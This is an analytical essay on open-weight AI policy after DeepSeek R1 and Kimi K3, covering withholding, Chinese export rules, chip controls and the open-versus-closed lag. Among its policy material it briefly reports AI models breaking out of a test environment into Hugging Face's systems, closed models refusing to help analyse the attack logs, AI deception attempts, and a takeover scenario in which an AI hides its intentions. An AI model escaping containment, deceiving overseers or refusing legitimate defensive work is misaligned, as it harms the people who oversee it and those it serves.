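Bourgon did not mention DeepSeek or R1. Ten months after R1's release, he called the worrying behaviour of current systems, such as attempts at deception, "concerning, but not catastrophic". He told the committee that one actor slowing down would not stop others from building dangerous systems, and he wanted an international agreement backed by the ability to restrict specialized chips and large data centres. So MIRI, one of the most worried organizations, still saw hardware as the means of control, at least for the largest systems.

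A rough calculation shows how little R1 settles about harm. Treat the risk from open weights as the chance that someone publishes a model above a dangerous-capability threshold, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{publication}) \times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{publication})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R1 leads both a worried person and a sceptic to raise their estimate of the chance of publication within some period from 30% to 50%. The worried person thinks the chance of catastrophe after publication is 10%, and the sceptic thinks it is 0.5%. The worried person's estimate of the overall risk rises from 3% to 5%, and the sceptic's from 0.15% to 0.25%. Both estimates rise by the same proportion, but the worried person's is still twenty times the sceptic's.

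People who hold the warning reading can reply that waiting for a better test would be foolish, because if weights are permanent, the first published model that proves the harm will also be impossible to withdraw. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't turn R1 into evidence of harm. A safer way to find out is to test closed models first, using what NTIA called the runway, though a short lag between closed and open models leaves little time to act on the results.

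### A plan that hardly changed

Mowshowitz wrote that his short-term plan did not change much after R1, and added, "This should make you suspicious!" He explained that R1 changed how urgent things were but not where he expected them to end up, and that the policies he favoured were already close to the least a government could usefully do. The most important was gathering information about what the largest developers were doing, which is useful whether the lead is long or short. He thought R1 was a reason to do more, but that American politics would not allow it.

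He wanted the government to have some information about large training runs, since President Trump had repealed the order that was understood to require companies to report them. He also wanted better security at the labs, cooperation with the American and British AI safety institutes and with China, and more research on alignment, including methods that might work for open models. People concerned about AI risk had asked for much of this before R1.

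A plan can reasonably stay the same when beliefs change, just as someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% will also take it when the chance is 90%. Mowshowitz also thought that failing to steer AI development would probably kill everyone, so he would not give up even if steering became much harder. He did now think the leads were much smaller. He attributed most of this change to V3, because R1 was less surprising to someone who had already seen what DeepSeek could do.

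That is a consistent position, but it limits how far R1 can count as confirmation. If Mowshowitz already expected open models to become dangerous eventually, R1 could only be evidence that it might happen sooner. B→R could have turned out to be false, for instance if reasoning had been very expensive to add to V3. But he formulated it after reading how DeepSeek had made R1, so R1 could not be an independent test of it. The better test was whether other developers could do the same with other base models. R1 gave people who had been counting on a long lead for closed models more reason to change their plans than it gave him.

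## The view that withholding Western weights cannot prevent spread

Other people drew nearly the opposite lesson from R1. They argued that American companies protect nobody by keeping their weights private if a company in Hangzhou can build a model close to the frontier and give it away.

In its strongest form, the argument is that neither American rules nor American companies' voluntary commitments bind DeepSeek, which built a near-frontier reasoning model and published the weights. Nobody can take those weights back, so anyone who wants to misuse such a model can get one, whatever OpenAI does with o1. Meanwhile, withholding has drawbacks. Customers depend on a company that can change or withdraw the model, outside researchers cannot examine it properly, and businesses and governments that want a model of their own build on a Chinese one. On this view, withholding does harm without any benefit,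 so it is a bad policy even if open weights are dangerous. Someone could therefore accept everything Mowshowitz wrote about misuse and still oppose withholding.

### Advocates outside the safety community

The people who made this case most prominently in January 2025 came from outside the AI safety community. According to ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that the news showed that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was overtaking America. He overstated the case, since OpenAI had already announced o3.

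LeCun added that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from Meta's Llama models. He meant this as praise for openness, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that withholding weights is futile. If Meta's publications helped DeepSeek, it might have taken longer without them.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, focused more on influence. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, he complained that some American companies had pushed for regulation by "hyping up hypothetical AI dangers such as human extinction". If America kept obstructing open models, he wrote, China would dominate that part of the supply chain and many businesses would use models that reflected Chinese values more than American ones.

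Ng's forecast has held up fairly well. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and Airbnb was running its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. Ng blamed regulation, but NTIA had declined to recommend restrictions in 2024, and American companies mostly kept their best weights private by choice, for commercial as well as safety reasons.

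The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, came closest to claiming that withholding weights is futile. Responding to calls to ban R1 or even make downloading it a crime, it argued that once a developer has released an open-weight model, restrictions inside the United States will have little effect on its use elsewhere. This is hard to dispute for a model that is already out, but it does not follow that a developer gains nothing by withholding an unreleased one.

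### An argument from inside it

*Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, makes a version of the argument from the community's own premises. The writer describes the mainstream approach as "AI alignment + access control", in which a few regulated companies develop the most advanced systems, align them with human values and control who can use them. The writer argues that R1 undermined access control, and calls the trend towards open models "unstoppable" because they were improving faster than closed ones and the public liked them.

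This writer expects misuse to bring more hacking and fraud, and possibly biological weapons, but still thinks the closed approach was wrong from the start because it would leave humanity's fate to the few people and AI systems inside a handful of companies. The writer argues that even perfectly aligned AI would serve its developers' goals, and that different developers' goals conflict. The writer therefore wants AI distributed widely so that no group can overpower the rest, and compares open models to a vaccine because small-scale misuse would force society to build defences.

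The writer's practical proposals are more cautious. Hosting platforms would refuse models that could carry out large cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and regulators would enforce a worldwide ban on any that get out. The writer concedes that defenders against a biological attack might lose even with better AI than the attackers have, because releasing a virus costs far less than vaccinating everyone. The writer therefore suggests removing dangerous biological knowledge from open models, which should barely affect their other uses.

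The post makes more sense if the unstoppable trend covers only open models of ordinary ability, because otherwise platforms could not stop the high-risk models either. On that reading, the writer rejects withholding by a few Western companies but hopes governments can agree to block the small class of models above a dangerous-capability threshold.

Malo Bourgon of MIRI, on the other side of the dispute, later reached a similar conclusion when he called for an international agreement. Both accept that a few companies can't prevent the spread alone, but they disagree about how much should stay closed and whether it is dangerous for a few organizations to hold the best models.

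### Who would have to withhold

The main reply to the futility argument is that R1 is evidence only about withholding by some developers, which is a much weaker measure than withholding by all of them. Even in the United States, Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models for years.

Suppose that developer $i$ is first able to publish a model with some given ability at time $T_i$, and let $W$ be the set of developers who withhold. The public gets the ability when the first developer outside $W$ reaches it:

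$$T_{\text{spread}}=\min_{i\notin W}T_i$$

Take four invented developers. A reaches the ability at month 0, B at month 4, C at month 5 and D at month 16.

| Who withholds | Month in which anyone can download the ability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A, B and C | 16 |

C's restraint achieves nothing while B publishes, but it delays spread by eleven months if A and B both hold back. The futility argument is right about C's position, which many Western developers share. The best open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, so an American company that publishes a weaker one adds very little to what people can already download.

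A's position is different, and OpenAI was in that position in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Had OpenAI published o1's weights instead of selling access, everyone would have had that ability sooner. Withholding the weights therefore delayed the spread by months, though it did not prevent it. The delay may have been longer than this comparison suggests, because the formula treats each $T_i$ as fixed. If DeepSeek learned from what American companies published or sold, more secrecy would also have delayed its reaching o1's level.

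A lead of a few months is valuable mainly if someone uses it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive security work, and kept it from everyone else because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A lead like this gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent model. The same few months would help less against a biological weapon, because a country cannot patch its population's immune systems the way a company patches its servers.

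People who think withholding is futile can answer that joint withholding is unrealistic because some developer will always release its weights. That is a prediction about what governments and companies will agree to, and R1 is weak evidence for it because nobody had asked DeepSeek to hold back as part of such an agreement. R1 did show that other developers will not hold back just because some American ones do. Seger and colleagues and NTIA had doubted the sixth expectation, that others would hold back too, and DeepSeek's release proved them right.

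### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

Much the same thing happened eighteen months after R1, with a much larger model. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and released its weights later that month. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that Moonshot said K3 rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the launch unsettled investors and led policymakers in Washington to consider a crackdown.

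According to Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed foreign organizations without a licence. He accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Moonshot denied the accusation, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*.

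A group of 179 startups and founders wrote to the administration opposing a ban on foreign models. Days later, on 24 July, a much more powerful group published a second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft organized it, and Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic refused to sign, citing misuse and the danger that authoritarian governments would overtake the United States.

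The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Its signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also said that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that America's leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy. They defended distillation as a normal technique. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* reports that they asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also reports that they acknowledged the risk that people will modify a model after release, but argued that openness helps researchers find flaws and improve defences.

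There was a recent example in their favour. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, and the company used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A defender with only closed models to turn to would have been stuck at a bad moment. (The attackers in this case were closed models too, which does not flatter the idea that keeping weights private keeps a model under control.)

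The signatories relied much more on the benefits of openness than on the futility of withholding, so their argument is closer to Ng's than to R Street's. In principle the two arguments are compatible, since publishing more American weights could change whose models people use without much changing what people can do. That holds only while American open models are no better than Chinese ones. An American company that published a model well ahead of K3 would be in A's position.

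Commercial interest explains much of who signed. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google can charge for hosting them. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the requests were addressed to the government and did not oblige any company to publish its own best weights.

K3 made an American ban on Chinese models seem possible, which forced companies to take sides. It also confirmed what R1 had shown, that a Chinese company can get near the frontier and will publish its weights, this time under much more American scrutiny. Neither release shows what would happen if the Chinese government decided against publication.

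### Scott Alexander's neutrality

Some people suspected that AI safety advocates were behind the talk of a ban. Scott Alexander, who has long blogged about AI risk, replied in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that most AI safety organizations had remained "quietly neutral." He knew of none that made opposing open weights central to its work. He was neutral himself, although he expected open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run.

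His reasoning relied partly on the best closed models staying ahead of the best open ones. He estimated the lead at about six months and expected it to last. If the closed companies learned to align their systems, those systems would have six months to warn people and prepare for a dangerous open model. They would have less time if the lead were three to four months, as Epoch AI has estimated.

Alexander also thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once a small one happens, so advocates should demand early action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not count hacking, because he expects criminals to do some billions of dollars of damage and governments to then act. Fighting a confident pro-open coalition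 before such damage occurs would, in his words, "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail."

He puts bioterrorism in the same category as hacking, but with less confidence. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small AI-assisted attack would then lead to a ban before a huge one became possible. The main weakness, he admits, is that attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so a small attack may not come first.

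How serious that is depends on how often attempts occur and how long the interval lasts. If attempts are independent and average $n$ a year, the chance of at least one in an interval of $t$ years is $1-e^{-nt}$. That chance is about 63% with two attempts a year and a six-month interval, and about 12% with one attempt every two years and a three-month interval. These rates are invented. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would help his argument, and he thinks hacking alone would probably be enough to get people's attention.

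Alexander thinks it is futile to campaign for restrictions on open weights now, but he doesn't think governments are unable to impose them. He expects them to do so in a panic after the first disaster. R Street's objection would still apply to such a ban, because it could not recall models that people had already downloaded, and an American ban would not stop Moonshot from publishing the next one. His plan works if the models published before the disaster are too weak to cause a much worse one, and if other countries also panic and impose bans.

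He also grants that advocates of open weights "have a point" about freedom, because open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and without them people could end up depending on a few corporations. Since he sees little downside to finding out whether defenders can cope, he would let them try.

### Whether China would join

Joint withholding would need China's participation more than any other country's. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise. He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable at the time.

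Beijing also had a lot to lose by intervening. Open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, can bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help startups attract investors and staff. American export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, so it suits them to let other people run the models. Cheap open models also undercut the American companies that charge high prices. Any agreement would have to offer Beijing something in exchange for these benefits or convince it that the danger to China outweighs them.

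Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to change the government's mind, since the state already monitors Chinese cyberspace closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could do so. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster takes this to mean that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

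Earlier in July, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, banning the export of some and requiring a licence for others. According to Shivam, one part covers models that took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, lists model weights among the controlled technologies.

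Kimi K3 is over the size threshold, but R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far below it. Training V3's base model took roughly $6 \times 37\text{ billion} \times 14.8\text{ trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3% of the computing threshold. The draft would therefore probably have covered R1 only because of its ranking, which shows that size and training computation can be poor measures of ability.

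The draft would not routinely block open releases. They would get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing", according to *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Technology that is already public would be exempt, though Shivam quotes an analyst who found it unclear what this would mean in practice. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes its scope as unsettled. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the rules a proposal. Thorbecke argues in the column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing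 is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

Companies changed their behaviour before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models less capable of offensive hacking. Tencent and Moonshot's approach resembles the LessWrong writer's proposal for biology, since the weights can still spread but with less of the dangerous ability. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told Ding and Anderson that removing dangerous material from training is cost-effective but imperfect.

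These are the best signs so far that developers outside the West might hold back, but they do not seem to be following a Western example. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber ability as a strategic asset, and fear of American models such as Mythos seems to have pushed it in the same direction. Weights that a government holds back for advantage are out of criminals' reach, but the government can resume publishing whenever that becomes more advantageous, so this kind of restraint is a poor substitute for an agreement.

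An agreement on publication would at least be easy to monitor, because weights published to the whole world, unlike a training run, cannot be hidden. However, the other side would discover a breach only after it had become irreversible.

The United States would have to restrain its own companies too, and it has shown little interest in doing so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on procurement bans and support for American open models. In November officials considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a new rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips through data centres abroad. None of these measures would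 prevent Meta or Nvidia from publishing weights.

In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After a second meeting in November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country loses customers by making that promise, but a limit on open weights would take away one of China's main advantages in the competition and require the American government to overrule most of its own technology industry.

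## The view that R1 was on trend and that chips matter more than weights

Within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had done roughly what existing trends predicted. He thought much less had changed than did the people who took R1 as a warning or those who took it as proof that withholding weights is futile. He thought the important question was how many chips China could get, and did not discuss that anyone could download the model.

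### The scaling curve and how it moves

Amodei's explanation starts with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more computing power. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of each dollar, for example by changing a model's design, and chips improve too. Amodei calls these gains "compute multipliers". If $C$ is the spending and $m$ the combined multiplier, his illustration amounts to

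$$S = 20 + 20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{m\,C}{\$1\text{ million}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the percentage of tasks solved. With $m=2$, a company can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million, or spend the same $10 million and reach 46%. Amodei wrote that companies put such savings into a better model, because more intelligence is worth so much to them. Cheaper training therefore leads them to spend more, which is why he found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

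His team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone shifted the curve by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total shift, including hardware, was about fourfold a year. Figures in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, imply the same rate. Lin and Heim write that algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. Together, these give a yearly gain of $2^{12/8}\times 2^{12/24}=4$.

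Companies also sometimes change what they scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled up the training of base models on internet text. In 2024 they added the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. In January 2025 they were still spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which a company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply.

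### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei thought that V3 was DeepSeek's real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He praised its engineering, including its use of the mixture-of-experts design. He found R1 much less interesting, because it added the reinforcement learning stage and essentially reproduced o1. (He left out R1-Zero, arguably the more original experiment.)

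He compared V3's cost with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He concluded that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less, though the difference was nowhere near as large as people were claiming. Many were comparing the $6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

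If costs fall by a factor $r$ each year, the older model is $t$ years old, and the new one is $d$ times worse on the scaling curve, then the new one should be cheaper by a factor of

$$r^{t}\times d$$

Amodei took $r=4$, $t=1$ and $d=2$, which gives 8. Setting $d=2$ assumes that a developer using the older model's methods could have matched V3 with half the older model's budget, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. It would therefore be normal for a model like V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he judged V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

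The figure of 8 is sensitive to his choices. He used a full year, although he estimated the age gap at 7 to 10 months, and the fourfold rate was a guess. The table keeps his factor of 2 and varies the rest. Its middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the rate for algorithms alone, which appears in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

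| Yearly fall in cost | Model 7 months older | 10 months older | 12 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (algorithms, 2020 estimate) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 times (algorithms, Epoch AI) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Only Anthropic knows exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is close to the trend at the two faster rates. If it cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper, a larger drop than any in the table, though not large enough to overturn anyone's view of the economics. "Roughly on trend" seems fair, but "probably not even that" requires either counting the full year of falling costs or assuming Sonnet was cheap to train.

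Others reached the same conclusion. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote that V3's small training budget was not surprising, because machine learning has always got cheaper. They described two effects of greater efficiency. Small developers can afford existing capabilities (the "access effect"), and rich ones can use the same techniques on far more chips to build something better (the "performance effect"). CSIS compared the trend with Moore's law, which for decades let people predict that computing would get cheaper but not which company would achieve it. The surprise, according to CSIS, was that a Chinese lab had done it. These sources are not fully independent, since Heim co-wrote both the RAND commentary and the ChinaTalk post, and CSIS quotes Amodei.

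Amodei agreed about what was surprising. He told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that three to five American companies had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. Even this surprised him less than it did most people, because Anthropic had been tracking DeepSeek for over a year.

The trend in costs does not predict whether a company will publish its weights, so it does not settle the downstream question. It may strengthen the reading of R1 as a warning. If the cost of a fixed ability falls fourfold a year, something that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years and $400,000 in four. Heim and Huang accepted that capabilities "will inevitably diffuse", and wanted governments to use the time gained from chip controls to build defences against harmful uses.

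### How long several companies could make reasoners

Amodei's most testable claim was that the crossover point would pass quickly. Several companies could make good reasoning models in January 2025 because the second stage of training was still cheap. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies scaled that stage up to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Taken literally, the prediction failed. Nearly two years later, Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reported that China's model-makers had been only around six months behind the Americans for some time. The number of serious contenders had also grown, with DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) all still competing alongside the much larger Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

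Amodei may have meant only the best reasoning models, and in the ChinaTalk interview he said that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on whether it could get chips on a much larger scale. Chinese companies did get more computing power, partly through gaps in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented remotely account for nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing power and smuggled chips for a further fifth. Some developers also seem to have saved computing power by distilling American models, though how much this helped them is disputed. So the claim that scale would reduce the number of competitors has not been cleanly tested, but anyone who relied on it in January 2025 to expect a quick return to a few American makers was wrong.

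### What R1 says about export controls

The Brookings Institution's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the controls may have sped China up. It reasoned that American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers could not get good performance by buying more chips and had to invent more efficient methods. It predicted that China will eventually make its own leading chips and then have both the chips and the better methods. Brookings also pointed to the black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power in other countries. It wanted America to stay ahead through investment and light regulation rather than by hindering its rivals.

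Amodei answered that DeepSeek had never been especially short of chips. He relied on reports that it had about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that this was a half to a third of what the major American labs had. The chips were a mix of H100s, which the United States had always banned from export to China, H800s, which it allowed until October 2023, and H20s, which it still allowed. He therefore argued that the export controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations, which he credited to talented engineers.

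He also did not think the controls were ever meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion and harder to hide $100 billion. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, he thought, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might use AI to build better AI and make their lead last. Hendrycks, who also saw chips as the main American advantage, had concluded from R1 that no plan should depend on such a lead.

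Amodei's scenario also assumes that nobody steals the finished model. A thief would not need the chips used to train it, but would still need a great many to run it for millions of users. Heim and Huang think chip controls work best against this kind of large-scale use, since AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve users. They think the controls do much less to stop one person from running one model.

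CSIS gave three further replies to the Brookings argument. First, every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency before the controls, and DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with it. Second, the argument doesn't account for how far China might have got with unlimited chips. Third, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China would have left one fewer for buyers elsewhere, mostly in America. Lin and Heim add that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

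Perhaps the best evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS nevertheless concedes part of Brookings's case. Many of DeepSeek's techniques suit the H800, which has slow connections to other chips because of the export rules, so the controls influenced which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for. This is far from showing that the controls sped China up overall.

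Defenders of the chip export controls said that R1 came too early to count against them. Heim and Huang said real restrictions began in October 2023 and expected them to have a strong effect only when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. This is reasonable, but such a defence can excuse almost any result unless somebody sets a date by which the controls should have worked. In 2026 the defenders could still point to smuggling and rented chips.

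A better test of this view began on 19 November 2026, when an American rule took effect covering overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one source said the rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases might come more than a year apart, up from about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

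Amodei's curve gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If China lost the quarter of its computing power that it rents remotely, it would need to become 1.33 times more efficient to make up for the loss, which would take about two and a half months if efficiency improves fourfold a year. Losing the fifth that comes from smuggled chips as well would raise this to about five months. These figures assume that the loss falls evenly, but it will fall unevenly because the big companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips and the small labs have not. They also leave out the growth of American computing power, which would widen the gap further.

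Brookings's long-run argument may also still hold. The bank UBS thinks domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later.

### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

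After Anthropic refused to sign the industry letter in support of open weights, Amodei explained the company's position in a statement on 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Publishing a model's weights is irrelevant to that danger, and the worst model might be one trained in secret and handed to the Chinese army. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, and thought open weights were potentially riskier in these cases, largely for Mowshowitz's reasons. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since few attackers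 are legitimate American businesses.

He asked for three things instead:

- The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To work, this would have to be global and include China.

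He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as an example.

Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails a test. A company could still offer a closed model to selected customers, but it could not limit access to published weights in this way. Applying the same test to open and closed models could therefore stop open releases above a dangerous-capability threshold. If China took part, the participating countries would in effect be withholding those weights jointly.

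Amodei still ranked his priorities much as he had in 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview, he had called the availability of the weights mostly "a red herring" and said that almost everything in his essay would have been the same if DeepSeek had only sold access to R1. Clark, his co-founder, had been alarmed by what publication made possible. Amodei thought a weak model was harmless either way, and he did not want a very powerful one to reach China through theft or release.

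His position on distillation changed the most. In January 2025 he took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on American models, but by July 2026 stopping distillation was one of his three demands. He had also become a little more hopeful about China. In 2025 he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation and thought it would need compelling evidence of danger, but by 2026 he thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible. His support for mandatory testing was not in the essay, but the essay was only about chips, and he had long supported some regulation.

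The narrow lead makes one part of his 2025 reasoning harder to defend. He had told ChinaTalk that America might get two years ahead and spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. With a lead of around six months, that work would use up all of it.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered the same charge in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* and thought that testing only models above a capability threshold and exempting smaller developers was a genuine attempt to answer it.

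A commercial motive would not make Amodei's arithmetic wrong, and evidence from outside Anthropic supports the yearly fall in costs. The motive matters more for his claims about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, because Anthropic holds much of the evidence. Amodei also points out that he opposes the ban on Chinese models even though it would shield American companies from competition. This counts only somewhat in his favour, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back the same Chinese competitors.

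## How close R1 was to the frontier, and how the gap has moved since

Amodei estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind comparable American models. DeepSeek described R1 in its release note as on par with o1, the full version of which OpenAI had released only a few weeks earlier. The size of R1's gap matters because many people had expected closed developers to keep a lead of a year or more. Estimates of the gap depend on the test, the closed model used for comparison, and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

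### Measuring a lag

Take some level of ability $s$ on a test. Let $T_{\text{closed}}(s)$ be the date when a closed model first reached it and $T_{\text{open}}(s)$ the date when an open-weight model first did. The lag at that level is

$$L(s)=T_{\text{open}}(s)-T_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

A single new model can produce several different lags, because it usually passes many levels at once.

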